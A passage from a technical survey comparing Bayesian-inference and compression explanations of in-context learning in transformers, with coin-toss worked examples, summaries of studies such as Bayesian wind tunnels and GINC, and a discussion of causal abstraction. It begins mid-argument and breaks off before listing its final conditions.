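The posterior probability of the first coin is $0.128/0.160 = 0.8$, so the next toss is heads with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. With a uniform prior over all biases, the probability of heads after the same three tosses is $3/5 = 0.6$.

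The two priors' predictions differ more when the data fit neither coin. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin are $4^{20}$ to 1, so the two-coin predictor gives heads a probability of 0.8. The uniform prior gives 61/102, or about 0.6, which is close to the observed frequency.

Researchers who train networks on a limited number of tasks face the same choice of priors. Suppose they draw $M$ tasks from a broad distribution, such as $M$ coins with uniformly random biases, and train only on those. The memorizing predictor is the Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the $M$ training tasks. The generalizing predictor is the Bayesian predictor whose prior is the whole distribution from which the researchers drew them. As Aswadi and colleagues define them, both use the same likelihood, and only the priors differ:

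$$p_{\text{mem}}(\theta\mid c) \propto p(c\mid\theta)\,\Pi_M(\theta), \qquad p_{\text{gen}}(\theta\mid c) \propto p(c\mid\theta)\,\Pi_\infty(\theta),$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $\Pi_M$ gives equal weight to each training task and $\Pi_\infty$ is the broad distribution.

The name "memorizing" can mislead, because this predictor stores tasks rather than sequences and still has to infer from the prompt which task it faces. In linear regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, it averages the stored weight vectors, with weights that fall as their errors on the prompt grow:

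$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_{m} w_m\, e^{-\sum_i (y_i - w_m^\top x_i)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{m} e^{-\sum_i (y_i - w_m^\top x_i)^2/2\sigma^2}} .$$

With a Gaussian $\Pi_\infty$, the generalizing predictor is ridge regression.

For any finite $M$, the theorem implies that the memorizing predictor minimizes the training loss, since the training distribution consists of those $M$ tasks. A network that matches the generalizing predictor has a higher training loss but does better on new tasks. Which predictor a trained network resembles depends on $M$ and on how long it trains.

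The prior also limits what a prompt can achieve. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer and an LSTM on coins with uniformly random biases. They then froze the weights and searched for prefixes that would make the networks predict optimally on a narrower set of coins. A soft prompt, which is a prefix of freely adjustable vectors in place of tokens, worked for a single coin with a bias of 0.2. Every prefix failed for an equal mixture of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, although adjusting the weights worked. The Bayesian account predicts this failure, because a uniform prior leads to a posterior with a single peak after any sequence of tosses, and predicting the mixture optimally requires a posterior with two peaks.

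The Bayesian account does not cover two other results of this study. The best soft prompt of six vectors worked better than any sequence of six actual tosses. A soft prompt also made an untrained transformer predict almost optimally on random coins, at least up to the sequence length used for tuning. Neither effect is an update of a prior on evidence, because the vectors do not correspond to any possible tosses.

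### Latent concepts in text

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that ordinary text has a structure similar to a division into tasks, because each document has a latent (unobserved) concept that persists from sentence to sentence. A short biography, for example, typically moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the later sentences, a language model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones.

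A prompt can reveal a concept in the same way. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the likely concept is a biography, and the next word should be "Polish". The model's prediction averages over concepts:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept}).$$

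As the examples accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the concept they share.

Prompts differ from typical documents. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the whole prompt is improbable under the training distribution, and standard theorems about the convergence of posteriors do not apply. Xie and colleagues therefore prove their own theorem for a simplified kind of text. They model each concept as a hidden Markov model (HMM), a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible token from each one. The concept determines the probabilities of moving between states.

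The analysis assumes that the language model fits the training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept is one of the training concepts. The delimiter between examples must identify a special set of hidden states without strongly favouring any concept. Prompt examples must begin similarly to text that follows a delimiter in training. The prompt's concept must also allow every transition and every token, so that no prompt is impossible.

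The proof compares the true concept $\theta^*$ with a rival $\theta$ through the average log-likelihood ratio per example,

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)} .$$

After $n$ examples, the data have multiplied the rival's weight relative to that of $\theta^*$ by $e^{n r_n(\theta)}$. If $r_n(\theta)$ approaches a negative number, this factor shrinks exponentially. Xie and colleagues show that it does so when

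$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\|\theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}} .$$

The left side is the evidence against the rival in an example of $k$ tokens, and the right side bounds the misleading effect of the unnatural boundaries between examples. If the inequality holds for every rival, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as $n$ grows. Longer examples help because every token, including those in the input, can carry evidence about the concept. Under further conditions, the excess error still falls roughly as $1/k$ when some rivals are too similar to rule out, because similar concepts give similar predictions.

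To test the account, Xie and colleagues generated a dataset called GINC from five concepts, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. They trained transformers and LSTMs on it and gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training data contained only one concept or had random transitions, or when the prompts came from concepts outside the five. These results fit the theory, but the experiments measured how often the top answer was correct, which is a weak test of whether the networks' probabilities matched the posterior predictive.

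The theory also cannot explain some of the differences between networks. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and the longest prompts, a 16-layer transformer reached 84.7% accuracy and an LSTM 95.8%, although their losses on held-out documents were nearly equal (1.33 and 1.35). Prompts are rare under the training distribution, so two networks can fit that distribution equally well and still perform differently on prompts. Rearranging the same four examples also changed the accuracy of a small transformer by 10 to 40%.

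Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on a text-completion task. Examples about twice as long raised its accuracy from 69.8% to 70.7%, a small gain in the predicted direction. Repeating the short examples, which made the prompt equally long without adding information, did not help.

### Comparison with exact posteriors

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested the network's probabilities directly. They used tasks where a formula or short algorithm gives the exact posterior predictive, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels. Each training sequence used a new instance of the task, so the network could not succeed by memorizing instances.

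One task uses a bijection, a random one-to-one mapping from a set of 20 symbols to itself. The network sees some symbols with their partners and must predict the partner of another symbol. After $k-1$ pairs, each of the $21-k$ unused partners is equally likely. The entropy of the correct prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, is therefore $\log_2(21-k)$ bits and falls from 4.32 bits at the first prediction to 1 bit at the 19th. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such mappings, and training used 150,000 batches of 64 sequences.

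A transformer with six layers and 2.67 million parameters matched the correct entropy to within 0.003 bits, averaged over 2,000 new mappings. Since different distributions can have the same entropy, Agarwal and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the exact answer. It was 0.00082 nats for new symbols (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and less than a millionth of a nat for symbols that had already appeared with their partners.

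The task is easier than one would expect from the number of possible mappings. For a new symbol, the best prediction depends only on which partners are already taken, so the network can rule those out without tracking which symbol each is paired with. It needs the pairs only when a symbol recurs.

Another task uses hidden Markov models with five hidden states and five visible symbols. Each sequence has new transition probabilities $T$ and new emission probabilities $E$, and it opens with a header that encodes both. The network then has to keep track of the hidden state. (The paper describes the prediction target in one passage as the next symbol and in another as the current state.) The exact method is the forward algorithm, which updates the probability $b_t(s)$ of each state $s$ after each observation $o_t$. If $T_{r,s}$ is the probability of moving from state $r$ to state $s$, and $E_{s,o}$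 the probability that state $s$ emits symbol $o$, the update is

$$b_t(s) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\Big(\sum_r b_{t-1}(r)\,T_{r,s}\Big)\,E_{s,o_t},$$

where $Z_t$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The sum moves the previous belief one step forward in time, and the factor $E_{s,o_t}$ favours states that are likely to emit the observed symbol.

The header supplies the parameters, so the network has to filter (update its estimate of a changing hidden state) but does not have to learn how the process behaves. This is closer to following an instruction than to learning a task from examples. In GINC, by contrast, the model had to infer from the prompt itself which transition probabilities applied.

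A nine-layer transformer with 2.68 million parameters matched the correct entropy to within 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 steps. The error grew smoothly to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 bits at 50, which suggests that the network had learned an update that works at any position. Testing on longer sequences matters because a variant with no attention in its top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 bits at 50.

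There are two reasons for some caution about the smallest of these numbers. To compare architectures, Agarwal and colleagues used another transformer of about 2.7 million parameters, and its error on the HMM task was 0.049 bits, roughly 650 times as large. They also report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats for this task and an average total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) of 0.018. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence that small allows a total variation distance of at most about 0.007, so the two figures cannot both be averages over the same predictions.

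The remaining tasks are linear regression and associative recall. In the regression task, a transformer with 857,000 parameters saw six noisy examples in three dimensions, and its predictions had a KL divergence of 0.034 nats from the exact answer. The figure for a purely feedforward network (an MLP) of matched size was 0.22. In the recall task, the network reads 16 pairs of cues and targets and then has to give the right target for a cue. The comparison also included Mamba, an architecture that replaces attention with a running memory of fixed size:

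| Architecture | Entropy error, bijections (bits) | Entropy error, HMMs (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

Under the theorem, every architecture has the same target, so the table shows which ones came close to it under one training procedure. Mamba, which has no attention, had the lowest error on the HMM task, so attention is evidently not essential for filtering.

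Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about something fixed but cannot track something that changes. Other experiments suggest that LSTMs can track change when they don't have to read its rules from the input. LSTMs did better than transformers on GINC, which also consists of HMMs, and Genewein and colleagues (2023) found that an LSTM matched an exact Bayesian predictor on coins whose bias changes at unannounced moments. In both cases the rules of change were the same throughout training, so the weights could store them, whereas in the wind tunnel the LSTM had to read new rules from the header and apply them.

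### A posterior over tasks

Proponents of the Bayesian view claim that the forward pass computes a posterior predictive over tasks, or over other hidden variables behind the prompt, such as the state of an HMM. They do not claim that the network has a posterior over its own weights. Agarwal and colleagues say this explicitly, and *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) repeats it. A Bayesian treatment of the weights would average the predictions of many networks with different weights. Here training produces a single set of weights, and the uncertainty is only about the hidden variables behind the prompt.

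Even if a model's predictions match those of Bayesian inference, its activations may not contain the posterior. A single prediction is also weak evidence of the model's implicit beliefs, because different posteriors can produce the same prediction. For example, the first toss has a 0.5 probability of heads if the coin is known to be fair, if its probability of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, or if that probability is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. These cases differ only over longer sequences, with probabilities of two heads in a row of 0.25, 0.333 and 0.34, respectively.

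Aswadi and colleagues use such differences by having a trained model generate many long continuations of a prompt. In the coin task, they compute the fraction of ones in each completed sequence, and the distribution of these fractions approximates the model's posterior over the bias. For a transformer trained on uniformly random biases, a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros gave a distribution close to the exact posterior, and an empty prompt recovered the uniform prior. In a regression model trained on eight tasks, however, a prompt from a new task gave a distribution that matched neither the memorizing nor the generalizing posterior. Aswadi and colleagues do not know whether the model departed from both posteriors or the method failed, because the method relies on conditions that are hard to verify for a trained transformer.

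The 2025 wind tunnels also tested inference only within a known class of hypotheses. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) extended them to tasks in which the class is uncertain. In one task, half of the sequences use an arbitrary bijection of 16 symbols and half use a rotation, which adds the same number to every symbol and wraps around at 16. After three pairs that fit a rotation, the posterior probability of a rotation is 210/211, because an arbitrary bijection would rarely fit that pattern by chance.

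A transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.12 bits of the correct entropy when the tokens were ordinary integers. When Dalal and colleagues relabelled the symbols differently in each sequence and gave their order in a header, the error rose to 1.28 bits, although relabelling does not change the Bayesian answer for a predictor that knows the order. A network with 316 million parameters also failed. Training succeeded with one fixed relabelling. It also succeeded with a different relabelling in each sequence when the special class consisted of mappings that return the original input when applied twice, which the network can recognise without arithmetic. The difficulty appears to be combining the header with arithmetic. A network trained only to invert the header's permutation reached 100% accuracy, but one that also had to do modular arithmetic with the result reached 18.6%.

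## The view that the model compresses its context

The posterior predictive minimizes log loss on average. A model's total log loss on a sequence, measured in bits, is the length of the message needed to transmit that sequence using the model's predictions, so training a model to predict also trains it to compress. On this view, a model learns in context because the earlier part of a sequence helps it encode the rest in fewer bits.

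### Log loss as a code length

Suppose that a sender wants to transmit a sequence and that the receiver has the same predictor $q$. The sender can use short codewords for items that $q$ makes likely and long ones for the others. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, restate a classic result of Claude Shannon's: there is a code that transmits the sequence without loss in

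$$L_q(x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2 q(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

bits, plus at most one bit for the whole sequence. The right-hand side is the summed log loss in base 2.

The predictor may change between items, as long as the receiver can reproduce the changes. A prequential code encodes each item with a predictor fitted to the earlier items. The receiver decodes each item and refits the predictor in the same way before decoding the next, so the sender never has to transmit the fitted model.

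For heads, heads, tails, the predictor with the two coins of bias 0.8 and 0.2 and the predictor with a uniform prior give these costs (rounded, so the columns may not add up exactly):

| Toss | Two coins: probability | Bits | Uniform prior: probability | Bits | 0.8 coin alone: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Heads | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
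| Tails | 0.24 | 2.09 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.32 |
| Total | | 3.64 | | 3.58 | 2.97 |

The last column gives the number of bits needed with whichever of the two coins is better in hindsight. The receiver does not know which coin that is, and telling them would take one more bit, for a total of 3.97. The mixture of the two coins takes only 3.64 bits. This is 0.68 bits more than the better coin takes, and the difference is called the regret.

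This regret can never exceed one bit. The mixture's probability for a sequence is a sum over the coins, so it is at least as large as any single term $p(\theta)\,p(x_{1:n}\mid\theta)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$L_{\text{mix}}(x_{1:n}) - L_\theta(x_{1:n}) \le \log_2\frac{1}{p(\theta)},$$

which is $\log_2 2 = 1$ for two equally likely coins. The bound holds for every individual sequence, whatever produced it. It does not guarantee a short code, however. For 60 heads and 40 tails, the mixture needs 113.2 bits, one more than the 0.8 coin, although sending the tosses as plain zeros and ones takes 100. The uniform prior needs 100.1 bits, about 3 more than the best bias in hindsight, 0.6.

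### Fit and complexity

Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that gives the shortest total message, counting the bits for both the model and the data. A more complicated model is better only if its closer fit to the data saves more bits than its longer description adds. The obvious way to apply this principle is a two-part code, which sends the model first and then the data. But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the description of a given model may be short in one code and very long in another. For neural networks, the obvious codes also give descriptions that are far too long. Blier and Ollivier calculate that a million weights at 32 bits each take about 200 times as many bits as the plain labels of the CIFAR-10 image dataset.

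Prequential codes avoid the problem because they never describe the weights. Blier and Ollivier compressed the labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 199 to 4.1 kilobits, and those of CIFAR-10 from 166 to 45.3, by repeatedly retraining a network on the labels sent so far. The model's complexity still affects the total, because a learner that needs many examples to find a good model predicts the early labels poorly, and those labels then take more bits to encode. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates the description length of the final model from these extra bits, measured as the area between the curve of successive losses and the level at which it flattens out.

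Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, apply the same reasoning to the forward pass. A transformer's frozen weights act as the learning algorithm, and the activations after $t-1$ examples hold the model fitted to those examples. The next-token loss summed over the prompt is then exactly the prompt's prequential code length. They conclude that training on this loss produces a learner that jointly minimizes the error on the examples and the complexity of the model it fits to them.

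The first step of this argument is an identity, but the second is looser. Elmoznino and colleagues define complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces the model, which nobody can compute in general. The prequential length plus the length of the learning algorithm is an upper bound on the shortest description of the data, but it has no separate term for the fitted model. The transformer's weights are also far longer than any one prompt. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore train on many tasks, so that the network cannot do well by memorizing a single dataset.

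Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, make part of the connection precise for ordinary training. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that an algorithm learns from inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, and let the regret be the prequential code length minus the final network's loss on the same labels. They prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{preq}} - L_{\hat\theta}] \ge I(Y;\hat\theta\mid X),$$

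where the mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that the weights carry about the labels. For deterministic training, this equals the expected description length of the weights in the best code for that algorithm's outputs, given the inputs.

The theorem requires the final network to give the training labels at least as much probability as one could by inferring them from the weights. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold when the network fits its data almost perfectly and many different sets of labels lead to the same weights. The second condition is doubtful for real networks, because changing one label will usually change the weights at least slightly. They could not check the theorem's requirement directly, so they measured the regret of 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training loss. They leave transformers to future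 work, so the theorem is at most suggestive for in-context learning.

### Experiments with a learner that only fits

To separate fit from complexity, Elmoznino and colleagues trained two transformers of the same design on different queries. Each transformer summarized the context in a short vector, from which a small network predicted the output for a query. One was trained on new queries, as in next-token prediction. The other was trained on queries taken from examples already in the context, so its training rewarded only fit to past data.

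The tasks were linear regression, sums of sine waves and the code-breaking game Mastermind. With short contexts, the network trained on new queries made better predictions on all three, and its advantage was larger on the harder tasks. With long contexts, the two networks predicted equally well. When versions of the networks had to output the coefficients of a polynomial, the one trained on old queries fitted the noise in 15 points with high-degree terms, while the one trained on new queries stayed closer to the true line or cubic.

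These results fit the compression account but do not favour it over the Bayesian one. The better network was trained on the same quantity that the test measured. A Bayesian predictor whose prior contains only lines would also leave out higher-degree terms.

A network trained from scratch by gradient descent on the same examples did worse than the transformer when there were few examples, caught up when there were many, and eventually did better on Mastermind. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that the transformer underfits because it has only one forward pass to fit the context, whereas gradient descent can run for as long as necessary. Performance also depended on architecture. Of four designs, only the transformer without the short summary vector did well on Mastermind, but Mamba models beat it on sequences from hidden Markov models. Despite its broad pretraining, GPT-4 did worse on Mastermind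 than a baseline that ignored the query and predicted each answer according to its frequency in the prompt.

### Why short prompts can be enough

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, work out how much of the loss a model can remove by learning. They assume that each document has its own hidden task $\theta$ and that all tasks come from a distribution with unknown features $\psi$. For $m$ documents of $n$ tokens each, the best possible average loss per token is

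$$\frac{H(D_{1:m}\mid\theta_{1:m})}{mn} + \frac{I(D_{1:m};\psi)}{mn} + \frac{I(D;\theta\mid\psi)}{n}.$$

The first term is the randomness that remains even for a predictor that knows every task. The second is the loss from having to learn what the documents have in common, spread over all $mn$ tokens. The third is the loss from having to identify the task of a single document $D$, spread over only that document's $n$ tokens.

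After enough pretraining, the second term is negligible. If the documents come from $N$ possible sources, the third is at most $\log_2 N/n$ bits per token, since $\log_2 N$ bits are enough to name the source. For a million sources, the bound is about 20 bits in total, or 0.2 bits per token over a 100-token prompt. The sources may be very complicated (Jeon and colleagues use whole transformers), because the model has already learned them and only has to tell them apart. The analysis assumes an ideal Bayesian predictor and a prompt from the same distribution as the training documents.

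*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the loss by position. The total loss is lowest when the loss at each position equals the uncertainty about the next token given the preceding ones. If the statistics of the source do not depend on position, this uncertainty can only fall or stay level as the context grows. The loss of a perfectly trained model must therefore do the same, whatever its architecture.

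How far the loss falls depends on the data. A model trained on one biased coin has nothing to learn from a prompt, because the tosses are independent and the weights already contain the bias. When each sequence comes from a different coin, every toss is evidence about which coin produced it. Riechers and colleagues call such a source non-ergodic, meaning that a single sequence does not show the statistics of the whole collection. Text from many books is also non-ergodic. After one mention of "Mr. Dursley", the next "Mr." is more likely to precede "Dursley" than "Wonka". Riechers and colleagues built a toy version of the book example and saw the sudden drop in loss associated with induction heads. A recurrent network without attention heads showed the same drop.

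They also trained transformers on $N$ coins with evenly spaced biases. For large $N$, the predicted excess loss after $\ell$ tosses is about $1/(2\ell)$ nats, so doubling the context halves it, and the trained networks followed this curve. Summed over $n$ tosses, the excess is roughly $\tfrac12\log n$, the standard excess code length in coding theory for learning one continuous parameter. On a fair coin the loss first rose, because the first toss always moves the prediction away from one half.

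The implication in the title holds when in-context learning has the broad sense that loss falls as context grows, the data resemble the training data, and the model has minimized its loss. Riechers and colleagues leave prompts unlike the training data to future work.

### Bayesian mixtures and other codes

A Bayesian predictor defines one kind of prequential code, which is the shortest on average when tasks come from its prior. A learner that refits a model by gradient descent defines a different code. For example, suppose a learner starts with a probability $p = 0.5$ of heads and after each toss moves $p$ a quarter of the way towards 1 for heads or 0 for tails, which is a gradient step on the squared error. If the tosses are heads, heads, tails, the learner gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.625 and 0.281, so the code takes 3.51 bits.

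This is shorter than either Bayesian code in the table. Averaged over all three-toss sequences from the two coins, the mixture's code is slightly shorter, at 2.76 bits against 2.78 for the gradient learner. The difference becomes large over long sequences, because with a fixed step size the gradient learner's estimate never settles and its excess code length keeps growing. Its code length also depends on the order of the tosses. It needs 3.33 bits for tails, heads, heads, while the mixture needs 3.64 bits for any order of two heads and a tail.

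Elmoznino and colleagues argue that their account is more general than the Bayesian one because it applies even to a collection of datasets that do not come from any well-defined distribution, and it does not require the learner to have a prior over models. They object that a Bayesian can explain any success on unfamiliar tasks after the fact by supposing a suitable prior. But their own explanation, that the learner may have helpful inductive biases, faces the same objection unless someone identifies those biases in advance. Regret bounds better support the claim of generality. Such a bound guarantees that a model's code is never much longer than that of the best predictor in some class, even when the data have no true prior.

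Excess code length can measure how far a model falls short without showing how it works. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, prove that the expected number of bits a context saves on later data equals the information the model stores about those data, plus a correction to its initial predictions, minus the loss from using the stored information badly. This identity holds both for activations computed from a prompt and for weights fine-tuned on the same examples. When the context fits in the window, any advantage of fine-tuning over prompting is a lower bound on that loss. For GPT-2, they estimate the loss to be at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token.

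Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, compared transformers with the exact Bayesian predictor for the training distribution. They first trained one small transformer on coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8 and another on coins with uniformly random biases, the two priors used above. On 256 predictions for sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the first transformer needed 2.293 fewer bits than the second. The difference between the corresponding Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

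Harder sources required larger networks. In one source, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of values that changed independently, and the assignment of symbols to pairs was different in every sequence. There are about 259 million distinct assignments, so not knowing the right one adds at most 28 bits to a Bayesian predictor's total loss. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor's expected loss was 0.038 bits per token above that of a predictor given full knowledge of the source. The excess was 0.040 for eight-layer transformers and between 0.13 and 0.14 for two-layer transformers, which had less training. The two-layer transformers did no better than a predictor that ignores the pairs.

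Transformers' errors outside the training distribution also resembled those of the Bayesian predictor. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on 64 symbols with a fixed assignment to pairs and then scrambled the symbols. They calculated in advance that the Bayesian predictor would keep losing 2.237 bits per token however long the sequence, and a transformer lost 2.309 after 1,024 tokens. In another test, they changed the rules for one or both values partway through a sequence, and changing both added twice as much loss as changing one. This is weaker evidence for Bayesian prediction because, as Feder and Urbanke note, any predictor that treats the two values separately and in the same way would show the same doubling.

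The networks had at most 26 million parameters, all the sources were synthetic, and the evidence concerns only the networks' predictions. Feder and Urbanke suggest that attention collects the relevant counts and the feedforward blocks turn them into predictions, but they have not yet compared the attention patterns and activations with the counts the Bayesian predictor needs.

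## When two levels of explanation can both be true

If Feder and Urbanke are right about how their transformers reach near-Bayesian predictions, each network fits two descriptions, one of the function it computes and one of the steps it takes to compute it. Psychologists have long argued about whether such descriptions complement each other or compete, mostly when discussing Bayesian models of the human mind.

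### Four views of how the levels relate

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, argue that the two kinds of explanation answer different questions. A physicist can explain bird flight by aerodynamics, and a biologist by muscles and bones. Both models predict how birds fly, but we shouldn't reject one because the other fits better. The physicist's model should instead be compared with other physicists' models. The best argument for this view is that one functional explanation can apply to systems with different mechanisms. An LSTM and a transformer that both match the posterior predictive distribution have different circuits, yet the same fact about the training loss explains why they make similar predictions.

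The accounts do compete if each claims to name the algorithm. Bayes' rule can state what one's beliefs should be, or it can serve as a procedure for updating them. According to Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, a system that runs the procedure has to store priors as probability distributions, estimate likelihoods from incoming data, and multiply the two for at least some alternative hypotheses. If a transformer's activations hold a single guess at the regression weights and nothing about alternatives or uncertainty, it does not run this procedure, however well its outputs match Bayesian predictions. Griffiths and colleagues suspect that nobody believes people run the procedure, but researchers make this claim about transformers when they say that a network stores a posterior and updates it.

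On a more cautious view, the Bayesian account only summarises behaviour. Bowers and Davis call this methodological Bayesianism, which uses the model as a benchmark for performance without any commitment about how the system reaches it. Most of the evidence consists of outputs, which supports this view because a shortcut that needs less computation can give the same outputs as full Bayesian inference. But a summary gives no reason to expect the match to continue on untested inputs.

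Others think that only a mechanistic account can be an explanation. *Maybe this old dinosaur isn't extinct* (2011) doubts that Bayesian models can give any insight into psychological processes and prefers explanations based on learned associations. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, take the milder position that Bayesian models must be developed together with mechanistic ones before they explain anything of substance. For neural networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count an explanation as faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so a different algorithm that produces the same outputs is not enough.

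Perhaps the best argument for this view comes from their opponents. Griffiths and colleagues concede in a footnote that a correct mechanistic model should fit behaviour better than a correct functional one, because only the mechanistic model accounts for deviations caused by the mechanism's limits.

### One posterior, two mechanisms

The two coins with biases of 0.8 and 0.2 show how the levels can come apart. If the coins are equally likely at the start, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by 4 and each tail divides them by 4. On a logarithmic scale, each toss therefore adds or subtracts $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the log-odds and the probability of heads on the next toss are

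$$L = (h-t)\ln 4, \qquad P(\text{heads}) = 0.2 + \frac{0.6}{1+e^{-L}} .$$

Two networks could compute this probability in different ways. The counting network keeps separate counts of heads and tails and combines them only at the last step. The log-odds network stores a single number, $L$, which starts at 0, rises by 1.386 after each head and falls by 1.386 after each tail. After heads, heads, tails, the counts are 2 and 1, the log-odds is 1.386, and both networks predict heads with probability 0.68. Their predictions match for every possible sequence, so we can't distinguish the networks by prompting them.

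The log-odds network comes close to running Bayes' rule by Bowers and Davis's standard, since its starting value encodes the prior and each addition to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. The counting network only keeps a tally until the end. Griffiths and colleagues describe a similar case from psychology, in which people store past events and recall those most similar to the present one. The proof that this method approximates Bayesian inference uses priors and likelihoods, but the method itself uses only memory and similarity.

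With a uniform prior over all biases, the right prediction is $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$, and the log-odds no longer suffices:

| Heads, tails | Log-odds $L$ | Two-coin prediction | Uniform-prior prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1.386 | 0.68 | 0.667 |
| 2, 1 | 1.386 | 0.68 | 0.600 |
| 20, 0 | 27.7 | 0.80 | 0.955 |
| 60, 40 | 27.7 | 0.80 | 0.598 |

The top two rows have the same log-odds but need different predictions under the uniform prior, and so do the bottom two. If we froze each network and trained a new output layer for the uniform prior, it could therefore work for the counting network but not for the log-odds network. However, transformers usually have information about position, which can provide the number of tosses $n$. The number of heads is $(n + L/\ln 4)/2$, so a new output layer with access to both $L$ and $n$ might work for a log-odds transformer too.

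If the new output layer works, it shows that the counts are available, but testing whether the network uses them requires an intervention. Suppose one run has 2 heads and 1 tail and another has 5 heads and 4 tails, so that both have a log-odds of 1.386. Copying the entire internal state from the second run into the first changes neither network's prediction, so it can't distinguish them. Copying only the count of heads gives the counting network 5 heads and 1 tail, which raises its prediction from 0.68 to about 0.80. No swap between these two runs can affect the log-odds network, because the one number it stores is the same in both. A partial swap that changes the prediction therefore rules out the log-odds network.

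Swapping whole states between runs with different log-odds would not help either. The prediction would change, but by the same amount in both networks.

### Causal abstraction

A simpler model is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the model's variables so that interventions on matching parts have matching effects. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) begins with a requirement that involves no intervention. Running the network and then applying the mapping should give the same result as applying the mapping first and then running the simpler model.

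For the counting network, let the simpler model be one that tracks only the log-odds. The mapping and the requirement are

$$\tau(h,t) = (h-t)\ln 4, \qquad \tau\big(u(h,t;x)\big) = U\big(\tau(h,t);x\big),$$

where $u$ adds one to the count for toss $x$, and $U$ adds $\ln 4$ for heads or subtracts it for tails. Suppose the counts are 2 and 1 and the next toss is heads. The network moves to 3 and 1, which translates to 2.77. Translating first gives 1.386, and adding 1.386 gives 2.77 again.

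The causal part of the definition uses interchange interventions. An interchange intervention runs the network on one sequence, replaces its two counts with those from another sequence, and makes the corresponding replacement in the simpler log-odds model. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often the two models' outputs then agree. Here they always agree, so the log-odds model is a causal abstraction of the counting network, even though the network keeps counts rather than a running log-odds.

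The reverse does not hold. A model with two separate counts is not an abstraction of the log-odds network. The network has the same internal state for 2 heads and 1 tail as for 5 heads and 4 tails, so no change to that state corresponds specifically to raising the heads count from 2 to 5 while keeping 1 tail.

Both networks track the odds between the two coins, but only one does so by keeping two counts. For that network, the Bayesian and mechanistic descriptions are both true, and both describe causes of its behaviour, though the Bayesian one leaves out the counts. The two kinds of description can therefore be compatible, but confirming the Bayesian one does not establish the mechanistic one.

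The definition is too permissive if the mapping $\tau$ can be any function. Suppose a network only stores the list of tosses and computes its prediction at the end. A sufficiently complicated $\tau$ could perform the Bayesian calculation on that list, and the network would count as tracking the posterior. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which treats explanations of networks as statistical estimates, warns that flexible mappings can give high interchange accuracy even when the network does not implement the proposed algorithm. It also cites a proof that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations for random networks. So the mapping has to be simple, and the swaps have to involve parts of the state as well as the whole.

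### Conditions for accepting both accounts

A Bayesian account and a mechanism are jointly well supported for a network if four conditions hold:

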